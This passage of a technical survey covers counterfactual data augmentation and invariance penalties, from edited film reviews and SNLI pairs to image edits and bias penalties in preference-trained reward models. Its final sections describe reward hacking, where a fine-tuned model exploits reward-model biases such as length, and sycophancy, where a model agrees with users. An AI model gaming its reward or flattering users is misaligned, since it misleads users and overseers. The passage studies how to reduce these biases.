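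NCM was also applied to features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. On a version of Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 78.1% with ordinary training and 81.2% with pairs constructed to match. Poor pairs did much worse than no pairs, with accuracy falling to 52.1% when each image was paired with its nearest neighbour and 26.9% when pairs were random. Errors may do less harm when edited examples are added to the training data than when pairs impose a hard constraint. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) reports a test in which substantially corrupted edits still beat the baselines, although it warns that edits made without regard to causal structure can hurt.

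A developer who uses counterfactual pairs still needs prior knowledge, but can supply it in a different form. Someone who photographs the same specimen through two similar microscopes doesn't have to list the differences, but does have to believe that none of them matters. Bai and colleagues think a developer without such a belief probably can't achieve robustness. If one feature causes the label and the label causes another feature, the data alone don't show that the second feature is the one to ignore.

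### When the old label is wrong

In the film example, changing the genre while keeping the reviewer's opinion fixed doesn't change the star rating, so the edited review can keep its label. In the helpfulness example, the label records how shoppers responded to the text. If changing Z changes something shoppers care about, they would have voted differently on the edited review, so the old label is wrong.

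Suppose that enthusiastic reviewers write detailed reviews and unenthusiastic ones write brief reviews because of their level of enthusiasm, that half of the reviews are enthusiastic, and that shoppers find 80% of detailed reviews and 40% of brief ones helpful. A developer adds a brief version of each detailed review and a detailed version of each brief one, copying the original's label. Half of the detailed texts are now originals, 80% of which are labeled "helpful", and the other half are rewritten brief reviews, 40% of which have that label. Overall, 60% of detailed texts are labeled "helpful", and the same calculation gives 60% for brief texts. A model trained on this data will learn that detail makes no difference to shoppers, which is false.

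If the developer instead asks shoppers to vote on the edited versions, the figures stay at 80% and 40%. The model then uses detail to predict the votes well, so it is not counterfactually invariant to sentiment. A strong penalty on differences within pairs returns both figures to 60% without new labels. The model cannot both fit the correct labels and be invariant here, and more pairs cannot settle whether sentiment's influence through detail counts as spurious.

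Causal direction also determines who can label edits meant to change the label. An editor can start from a new film rating and write a review to fit it, much as a reviewer does. An editor can also try to make a review more helpful, but only readers can say whether the edit worked.

### What pairs leave open about the intended features

Counterfactual pairs hold the intended features fixed, so they don't show how those features relate to the label. Suppose every training review either praises both the acting and the plot or criticises both. A linear model can divide the weight between the two opinions in any way without changing its predictions on the training data. Pairs that vary the genre don't separate the opinions either, so the prediction for a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot is arbitrary. Editing only the remarks about the plot, and changing the rating to match,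 would supply the missing information.

Confounding can leave a more misleading gap. Suppose half of a shop's reviews are of books, and that 80% of book reviews and 20% of other reviews mention characters. Shoppers mark 70% of book reviews and 30% of other reviews as helpful, whether or not they mention characters. Then 62% of reviews that mention characters are marked helpful, compared with 38% of the rest. Sentiment doesn't affect whether a review mentions characters, so this feature belongs to the intended part. The best invariant predictor will therefore score reviews that mention characters 24 percentage points higher, even though adding a mention would not make shoppers more likely to mark a review as helpful.

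Exact pairs that vary the sentiment can't reveal this mistake, because the predictor is invariant to sentiment. Edits that add or remove mentions of characters would reveal it if shoppers then voted on the edited versions. The developer could also include product type in Z, but would then have to ask again whether Z contains everything it should.

Counterfactual pairs also don't remove the need for conditions on what may change between training and use, because the best invariant rule can reverse when the mix of products changes.

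### Can ordinary data supply the missing half of a pair?

Pairs are expensive, so it would be useful to compute the missing version of each input from ordinary data. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a limit on this. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and consider two models of an outcome under two settings of Z:

(Y(0), Y(1)) = (U, U) and (Y(0), Y(1)) = (U, 1 − U).

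Under either model, the outcome is uniformly distributed for each value of Z, so even an infinite randomised experiment can't distinguish them. If we observe Y(0) = y, then Y(1) is y in the first model and 1 − y in the second. Guessing ½ minimises the larger of the two possible squared errors, and the error is then (y − ½)² under either model. Its average over y is 1/12, the same as if we ignored y. One exact pair would show which model is right, unless y = ½.

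The two examples in a real counterfactual pair must share everything, including random noise, except the effects of Z. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual pairs from interventional pairs, which match the recorded variables but draw new noise. Asking a second, similar diner to review the Indian meal produces an interventional pair. The reviews will differ for reasons unrelated to cuisine, and a penalty that forces equal predictions will treat those differences as spurious too.

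*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) notes that counterfactual probabilities are usually undetermined even when the true causal graph is known, so the graph alone usually isn't enough to compute the missing half of a counterfactual pair. Results that do identify counterfactuals therefore also restrict the structural equations. *CAFE* (2026) gives conditions under which each candidate graph implies a single counterfactual outcome. Different graphs may still imply different outcomes, so a developer who generates pairs this way still has to choose a graph.

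Hidden common causes are another obstacle, which an instrument can sometimes overcome. An instrument is a variable that is independent of the hidden noise and affects the outcome only through the outcome's recorded causes. For example, a randomly assigned prompt could be an instrument if it makes reviewers more positive and doesn't otherwise affect what they write. Earlier work showed that instruments can make counterfactuals identifiable in invertible models of a single number, under some additional conditions, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this result to several dimensions.

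When the noise behind a variable has several dimensions, the data do not in general determine the mechanism that produced the variable. This matters for texts and images, which have many dimensions. *CEPAE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactual time series, cites this impossibility result from Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023). It acknowledges that the result applies to its own method, but argues that small errors may be tolerable in practice. For NCM, whether errors are tolerable would depend on their size compared with the spread of the pairs.

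### Counterfactuals from two extra environments

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that data from a few environments can determine counterfactuals without any pairs, under strong assumptions. Each recorded variable must be a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and only the noise distributions may differ between environments. Given a base environment and two sufficiently different auxiliary ones, every model that fits all three implies the same counterfactuals.

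The two models from the lower bound show why extra environments help. Suppose the average of U rises from ½ to ⅔ in a new environment. In one model, the outcome is U for both values of Z, so its average rises to ⅔ for both. In the other, the outcome is U for one value of Z and 1 − U for the other value, so the averages are ⅔ and ⅓. Unpaired data can now distinguish the models, provided we know that the functions stayed the same and that the distribution of U changed in the same way for both values of Z.

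The general proof first finds the causal order. Suppose the sentiment of a review affects its length, and both are recorded as continuous numbers.

1. In each environment, calculate how the logarithm of the probability density changes with a small change in each variable.
2. Subtract each auxiliary environment's result from the base environment's. A term that depends only on the causal functions cancels, because those functions are the same everywhere.
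3. For each variable, divide the first difference by the second. Length affects nothing else, so its ratio depends only on its own noise and is independent of sentiment. The ratio for sentiment depends on both noise terms and is associated with length.
4. Place the variable whose ratio is independent of the others last in the causal order, remove it, and repeat.

Once the order is known, the data also determine the functions, except for the scale of each noise term. This scale doesn't affect counterfactuals. In the earlier example, where X = 2Z + noise and we inferred a noise of 3, we could instead record the noise as 30 and divide it by ten in the equation, and the counterfactual would be the same.

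The theorem requires an acyclic graph and an invertible relation between the noise terms and the recorded variables. It also requires faithfulness, which means variables are independent only where the graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. The distribution of every noise term must change across the environments, which Montagna and Locatello acknowledge is a strong requirement for large graphs. They also assume there are no hidden common causes and no selection.

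That last assumption excludes the confounded and selected data that Veitch and colleagues set out to handle. The other requirements are also hard to meet in text classification. The method needs recorded causal variables such as sentiment and length, and a label that is 0 or 1 can't be an invertible function of continuous noise.

Montagna and Locatello tested only how well their method recovers the causal order, using simulated data with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. On a scale where 0 is a perfect order and a random order scores about 0.5, the method's error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20. Four established methods that don't use multiple environments did no better than random. An error of 0.3 leaves many causal relations in the wrong order, and a counterfactual review computed from the wrong order could change the intended features along with Z.

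## How well has training on counterfactual examples worked?

Training on human-edited examples has made sentiment classifiers more accurate on text from new sources, but it has helped sentence-pair classifiers much less. Nearly all the experiments use label-changing edits rather than counterfactual pairs, so they test only indirectly whether a model ignores the spurious factor Z.

### Film reviews edited by hand

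In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite sentiment, with no unnecessary changes. For example, one worker changed a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. The genre stays the same, so "horror" appears equally often with either label in the combined data.

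The table shows the accuracy of two models on original and rewritten reviews. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, rewrites | BERT, originals | BERT, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
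| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Training on 19,000 ordinary reviews didn't give the same benefit as including rewrites. The proportion of rewrites also matters, at least for the SVM. When most of the training reviews had no rewritten version, words like "horror" still helped to predict the label, and accuracy on rewrites was 11 points lower than with equal numbers of original and rewritten reviews.

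The rewritten test reviews came from the same editing process as the training data, which favours the models trained on edits. Kaushik and colleagues also tried five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, which are a fairer test. Models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 percentage points.

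### Sentence pairs edited by hand

The same researchers collected edits for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. Workers changed one sentence at a time to produce each of the other two labels, so every original pair gave four new ones. BERT trained on the resulting 8,300 pairs scored 64.6% on test pairs with an edited first sentence, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary test pairs it scored lower, at 73.5% compared with 77.8%.

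The edits did weaken one known shortcut, which is guessing the label from the second sentence alone. A small network that saw only that sentence was right 60.2% of the time after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% of the time after training on the edited set. Always guessing the most common label is right 34.7% of the time.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the same 8,300 edited and original pairs with random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on MNLI, which draws its sentences from more varied sources. Training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than training on the ordinary samples, so adding edited pairs helped no more than adding new ones.

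Part of the reason may be that the edited set was more repetitive. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, so they see no obvious reason to pay for edits collected this way.

### Why edits can help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to explain the benefit. Suppose a hidden cause U influences both an intended feature A and a spurious feature B, and the label depends only on A:

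A = U + N₁, B = U + N₂ and Y = A + N₃,

where U and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. A regression that sees A exactly gives it a weight of 1 and ignores B. If the model sees A only with a further error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because B now helps it guess the true value of A. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data is in a similar position, since it represents the meaning of a text imperfectly.

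An editor who sets A independently of U breaks the link between B and the label, so the weight on B is zero even if the model still measures A with error. The argument also holds in the anticausal case, where the editor changes the label and writes the text that would have followed from it, so causal direction doesn't change what ideal edits achieve.

Researchers tested the idea on real reviews by replacing words in the training data with random ones. Replacing the words that editors had changed reduced the SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing all the other words reduced accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The editors had evidently chosen words that mean the same thing for restaurants as for films. The results for BERT were less clear, because replacing the other words also lowered its accuracy on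 Yelp, by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 points for the edited words.

### What incomplete edits leave out

This explanation assumes that the edits change every intended feature. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that a model can learn to ignore intended features that the edits leave unchanged. Suppose every editor reverses the sentiment of a review by rewriting the remarks about the acting but not those about the plot. Praise for the plot then appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does, so the model learns to ignore it.

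Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Suppose that in Joshi and He's linear model, the spurious features are as informative as all the intended ones together, and the editors change only features carrying a quarter of the intended signal (measured by its squared size). Joshi and He measure error as the average squared distance from the ideal predictor's output when the spurious features become pure noise. Working through this case gives an error of 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

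Joshi and He then sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are the results for edits that only insert words:

| Type of edit in the test data | Trained on insertions | Trained on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Replaced words | 67.8% | 75.2% |
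| Added or removed negation | 55.0% | 69.3% |

Mixing more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 raised accuracy on MNLI. Adding more edited data from the same collection was less useful. Edited pairs did better than ordinary pairs on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples, and ordinary pairs did better beyond that. Edited data lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data instead of 59.7%, a difference within the noise.

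The edits also strengthened one of the shortcuts they might have removed. Pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were usually contradictions in the original data, and even more often in the edited data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, training on the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had seen the same weakness on pairs whose second sentence ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true".

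### Do the early results conflict?

These results mostly fit together once we take the test sets into account. Kaushik and colleagues found their large gain on SNLI using pairs edited the same way as the training data, while Huang and colleagues tested on unedited pairs. Joshi and He did find a small benefit on MNLI, but with 1,400 examples instead of 8,300.

The results for sentiment and sentence pairs probably differ because the edits cover different shares of the features that determine the label. A film review expresses its opinion many times, and an editor has to change most of those expressions to reverse it. The label of a sentence pair can depend on a single verb, number or place, so a minimal edit changes one feature and leaves the others as they were. This is my interpretation, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of coverage.

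Two later papers support the emphasis on coverage. *NeuroCounterfactuals* reports that its larger machine-written rewrites did better than human edits in some sentiment tests. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* calls the model's narrow focus on edited features "myopia" and adds two training constraints so that the model also learns the other features.

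### Edits written by machines

Early automatic edits were poor substitutes for human ones. In their paper on the linear model, Kaushik and colleagues used four style-transfer systems, published between 2017 and 2020, to reverse the sentiment of reviews. They trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. In their table, the automatic edits did better than the same amount of original data in only 8 of 48 comparisons, although they write that this happened often. Human edits did better than original data in all 12 comparisons.

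Language models now write much more convincing edits, so checking the edits has become the harder problem. The usual check is to have another model, called a judge, classify the edited text to see whether the label has changed. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared 15 judges on text from five generating models and collected verdicts from 90 people. Whether an edit counted as successful depended on the judge. The most reliable judges were independent of the generator and had not been fine-tuned. Choosing judges whose verdicts matched people's also led to models that performed better after training. The paper concludes that a fully automatic process may be inadequate.

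A correct label doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. Each additional change to the text could alter Z along with the intended content. *iFlip* (2026), which uses feedback from a language model to revise an edit repeatedly, describes a trade-off between changing the label reliably and changing little of the text. It reports a better balance than earlier methods but uses much more computation.

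Other methods aim the edits at a particular shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds two-word phrases strongly associated with one label. A language model then rewrites the first sentence of the pair to change the label, leaving the second sentence as it is, and several judges check the result. The phrase then appears with conflicting labels. This is reasonable for sentence pairs, because no phrase in the second sentence should determine the label by itself. In sentiment analysis, the same search would also find phrases like "waste of time", which a model ought to use.

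*CoBA* (2025) aims to reduce several biases at once. It breaks a text into short statements of subject, relation and object, changes some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the result. The paper warns that examples generated for one model may not help another, so a developer who changes models may have to generate the data again.

Even a fluent generator has to infer facts that the text doesn't reveal. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) considers a generator that infers the most likely context and edits the text accordingly. For example, the generator might treat a positive review as the work of a straightforward reviewer who likes the product. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the true counterfactual would be different. The paper proves that training on any number of such edits doesn't guarantee an invariant model.

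### Edited images

In images, the corresponding mistake is that a requested change alters other attributes too. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows that when a standard image generator was told to change the disease finding in a chest X-ray, the patient's apparent race and sex also shifted. The paper's method controls groups of attributes separately, which reduced these shifts without weakening the intended change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in photographs of faces, where fast methods may change a person's gender along with their hair colour.

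*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out that a text prompt contains no causal structure, so the generator relies on the correlations in its training data. These include the correlation that the developer wants to remove.

Edits that change a patient's apparent sex while adding disease can create a correlation between sex and disease that a classifier may learn. Suppose half of a set of healthy scans are of women, and we add a diseased version of every scan. If the edit makes one woman in five look male, 60% of the diseased scans will look male, compared with 50% of the healthy ones. The papers on image generators show that such shifts happen, but their size depends on the generator and the attribute, so we can't infer a general error rate from them.

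Generated images can still help. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) trained classifiers on 1,000 photographs of faces and then added 100 edited ones. Images with changed makeup raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 91% to 95%, and images with changed fringes raised an age classifier's accuracy from 68% to 96%. These gains are measured against the original classifiers, which had less training data, so they may not come from the edits themselves.

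*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) has a design that can separate them. A "teacher" decides whether to keep each generated image. The teacher can be a person, a model trained on data without the shortcut, or a rule that checks whether the edit falls mainly on the relevant part of the image. The control is a teacher that decides at random. If training with the real teacher works better than training with the random one, the selection must be responsible for the difference.

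### Testing a classifier with generated counterfactuals

A generator can also supply the missing versions of a test image, which allows a direct estimate of how far a classifier is from invariant. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, do this for classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Their procedure works like this:

1. Infer the background facts about the patient from the X-ray and the recorded attributes.
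2. Generate 16 versions of the X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, with the background facts held fixed.
3. Run the classifier on every version.
4. Average the 16 predictions, and record how much they vary and how often the decision differs from the one for the real X-ray.

To test whether the resulting measures detect bias, they built classifiers with known biases. Some were trained on data in which most diseased men and healthy women were missing, some on data with a similar correlation with age, and some had a fixed amount added to their scores for women. Each kind of bias came in three strengths, giving nine steps from a less biased classifier to a more biased one. On a test set of 5,180 X-rays, ordinary cross-entropy rose in 6.33 of the nine steps, averaged over three runs, while the average cross-entropy over the generated versions rose in 8.66.

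Some of these measures can be calculated without knowing which patients have the disease. Ibrahim and colleagues report that their measures of stability correlate strongly with performance gaps between patient groups, so a hospital could use them before labelling its own X-rays.

The method also makes better use of small groups. An ordinary test estimates the average prediction for women from only the women in the data, while this one uses a female version of every patient. If 200 of 5,000 patients are women and generator noise increases the variance of the predictions by half, the variance of the estimate is about 17 times smaller. This assumes a correct causal model. Adding more patients does not reduce a systematic error in the generator.

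Such an error could be large. On the first test set, the classifier with no added bias had a cross-entropy of 0.444 on real X-rays and an average of 0.594 on generated ones. That increase is larger than the further rise to 0.699 for the classifier given the strongest sex bias in training. On X-rays from another source, the classifier with no added bias changed its decision in 14.3% of generated versions, compared with 15.8% for the one with that sex bias. The 14.3% may reflect real reliance on age and sex, faults in the images, or both, so I would trust the method more for ranking classifiers than for measuring how invariant any one of them is. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using it alongside checks of the generator and ordinary tests on outside data.

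### Counterfactual examples compared with penalties

Few studies compare counterfactual examples with penalties on the same task. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* compares its generated examples to a combination of reweighting and invariance penalties. Its main task is prediction from clinical notes. The spurious factor is the caregiver who wrote the note, and the models are tested on notes from other hospitals.

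Bai and colleagues compared their pair-matching method, NCM, with IRM. They used CLIP features in all the models and chose the settings without data from the test distribution.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 11.8% | 70.7% |
| LISA, which mixes training examples | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| NCM with constructed pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |

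NCM did best on Waterbirds, but on Colored MNIST LISA did equally well without counterfactual pairs. Some of the gap between NCM and the methods that don't use pairs also comes from how their settings were chosen. When validation data came from the test distribution, most of those methods reached between 20% and 66% on Colored MNIST, while NCM improved only to 71.4%. Pairs evidently made the result depend less on knowing the test conditions in advance.

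This comparison omits both the marginal and the conditional penalty on Z. No study described here compares training on counterfactual pairs against each penalty on both a causal-direction and an anticausal task. The reviews with artificial suffixes would suit the anticausal half of such an experiment, because their counterfactuals are exact and both penalties have already been tested on them.

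## Do these results carry over to reward models trained on human preferences?

A reward model is also a predictor, so the same theory applies to it, but choosing the right penalty is harder. Preference data seldom follow one simple causal graph, and people's choices determine rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. Penalties and counterfactual examples have both reduced known biases in experiments, though the better penalty was often not the one the researchers' own causal graph implied.

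### How choices become rewards

A reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Developers use these numbers to fine-tune a language model, by having it write responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. To train the reward model, they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Most reward models assume the Bradley-Terry formula,

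P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If y₁'s reward is 1 point higher than y₂'s, annotators should choose y₁ 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if rewards of 3 and 1 fit people's choices between two answers to a cooking question, rewards of 103 and 101 fit them equally well. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether a good answer about cooking deserves a higher reward than a good answer about tax.

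Any feature that is more common in chosen responses can raise the reward. Annotators may mistake length for thoroughness, prefer answers that agree with them, or judge a response differently when it mentions a demographic group. Length, agreement, and group mentions can therefore each act as the spurious factor Z. Fine-tuning then makes the problem worse, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly, which is known as reward hacking.

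### Which causal graph fits preference data?

Annotators read the responses before they choose, so the text causes the label, as it does with helpfulness votes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a graph with this direction. The text determines the true reward and the reward determines the choice, but Z also has an arrow straight to the choice, which represents annotator bias. The intended part of the text is linked to Z only through

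X_Z^⊥ → reward → choice ← Z.

The choice is a collider, so the graph implies the marginal independence, and conditioning on the choice would open the path.

For example, suppose responses are good or bad and long or short, with all four combinations equally common, and annotators compare two at random. They prefer good to bad 75% of the time when the lengths are equal, and long to short 75% of the time when the quality is equal. If the two effects add in the Bradley-Terry formula, 64.5% of the short responses they choose are good, compared with 59.2% of the long ones, because a short response needs more quality to win. A reward that tracks only quality therefore fails the conditional test, although it passes the marginal one.

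How developers sample responses can add another path. If they collect responses from several language models, the stronger models may write better and longer answers. Quality and length then share a cause, so even an ideal reward fails both tests.

Prompt difficulty can have the same effect, because a hard question may call for a long answer and also make a good answer less likely. Difficulty can therefore make length correlate with quality across the dataset, which matters for any penalty that pools responses to different prompts. It can't explain why an annotator preferred one answer to another, since both answers were to the same prompt.

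### A penalty on the reward

The penalty that Wang and colleagues derive from their graph does pool prompts. They sort all responses by length into M bins and minimise

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)),

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. The MMD is the same measure of difference between distributions as before. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. A batch of 128 preference pairs contains 256 responses, so with 30 bins there are fewer than nine responses per bin.

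Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They don't derive this version from the graph but give a practical reason for it, that developers mostly care about a model's ability to generate the chosen responses. They also write down a version for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In the DPO version, the penalty applies to the ratio of the probabilities that the fine-tuned and starting models assign to a response.

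Pooling prompts has another drawback. Preferences don't determine the constant added to every reward for a prompt, but the penalty depends on it. Suppose a reward model gives every long response 1 point more than every short one. Two prompts have the same number of responses, but 90% of the first prompt's responses are long, compared with 10% of the second's. Subtracting 1.25 from every reward for the first prompt makes the average rewards of long and short responses equal. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD falls from 0.79 to 0.015. But long responses still get 1 point more than short ones under both prompts, and no preference between two responses to the same prompt has changed.

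### Four tests of the two versions

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on four biases. For each bias, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3 8B, trained reward models, and used the reward models to fine-tune it further.

They tested sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with prompts in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

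Wang and colleagues tested for concept bias using reviews from Yelp, the film site IMDB and Amazon's shoe section. They filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. Each prompt asked whether a review was positive or negative, and the correct answer was the chosen response. Their bias score measures how much mentioning the concept shifts the model towards "positive" or "negative", with 0 meaning no bias.

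For discrimination, they used 35,567 conversations that mention demographic terms, sorted into 60 groups by age, gender and race. They then measured how much these attributes changed the model's yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
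| Concept bias, Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Concept bias, IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Concept bias, Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Effect of demographic attributes | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The concept scores are averages over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the sign.

For length, Wang and colleagues compared many training runs and found that both versions did better than an ordinary reward model combined with an explicit length penalty. The researchers also had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt, and a larger λ moved shorter responses up the ranking. Because the responses were ranked within each prompt, the penalty did more than shift all of a prompt's rewards by a constant.

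### Is the better version the one the graph implies?

The graph implies that the marginal penalty is the right one, but it was clearly better only for discrimination. The sycophancy and concept results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because the data in both cases don't follow the graph.

In the sycophancy data, the researchers added the phrase to responses based on whether they had already been chosen. The label therefore causes the spurious factor, and quality affects the phrase through the label. This is the label-driven case of Kaur and colleagues, which requires the conditional penalty. The marginal penalty works against a perfect reward here, because 80% of the responses with the phrase are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it.

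The prompts also limit what this test shows about sycophancy. The user's suggested answer is always correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The test measures whether a model picks up a stock phrase, and provides little evidence about whether it would agree with a user who is wrong.

In the concept data, the spurious factor is in the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses share it. Suppose a reward model gives the high reward to "positive" when a review mentions food and to "negative" otherwise. Every prompt then has one high and one low reward, so this shortcut passes the marginal test exactly. It fails the conditional test because the correct answer gets a low reward when a negative review mentions food. This may explain why the conditional version left a smaller bias for eight of the nine concepts. The marginal version still reduced the bias every time, so the models can't have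 been using exactly this shortcut.

Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because a model that is close to guessing will have a low bias score. On Amazon reviews, the conditional version was right about 83% of the time, compared with 62% for the marginal version. On IMDB, the conditional version was right only 59% of the time, compared with 88% for the marginal version and 74% with no penalty.

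The discrimination result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how demographic terms became associated with annotators' choices in those conversations. All the models showed little bias when the prompts explicitly stated age, race and gender. Most of the difference came from prompts that indicated race and gender only through a name. On those prompts, the conditional version increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264, while the marginal version reduced it to 0.070.

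### Separating causal from non-causal features

Both penalties require the developer to name the spurious factor. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this. Their method splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts, one meant for causal features and the other for non-causal ones. Training then has four aims:

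1. The reward depends only on the causal part and has to predict annotators' choices.
2. A limit on the information in each part discourages the model from keeping irrelevant detail.
3. A second predictor tries to guess the choices from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from the two parts together, so the encoder can't simply discard information.

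However, these aims do not distinguish what annotators should reward from what they did reward. If annotators favour long answers, length predicts their choices. Leaving length in the non-causal part would help the second predictor, so training pushes length towards the causal part, where it affects the reward.

The results are better than this argument would lead one to expect. Yang and colleagues repeated the 80% and 20% set-up with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". For testing, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones. Their reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to training on clean data, compared with 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. Fine-tuning with their reward model gave 74.0% accuracy on mathematical problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary one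 and 72.5% for the best competing method.

On those problems, the average reward for chosen responses hardly varied with length, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower rewards. The direction of a length bias evidently depends on the task. But this test covers only chosen responses, so it checks at most half of the conditional independence. It is also sensitive to each prompt's constant because it averages over prompts.

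### Editing the features that should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the spurious factors unnamed. Its method, Crome, instead uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter for each question, such as accuracy, and to rewrite responses to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. These edits change the label, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

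Such edits often change length too, since a clearer answer may be a longer one. Crome therefore also pairs two responses with an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the training data label them as tied, with the loss

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the difference between their rewards. The loss is lowest when Δ = 0. But a reward that adds a bonus for length only when a response is relevant would satisfy every such tie, so the ties don't guarantee invariance on real questions.

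Srivastava and colleagues considered paraphrasing a response and labelling the two versions as tied, which is closer to a counterfactual pair. They warn that changing the style can also change the content, since a shorter version of a proof may lose a necessary step. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them. Ties made with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model ranks the better response first. Another kind of tie did best on reWordBench, which alters the inputs without changing their meaning. For those ties, a language model rewrote the worse response to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style.

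With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. The quality of the edits matters: when a weaker language model wrote them, Crome still led RRM, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.3.

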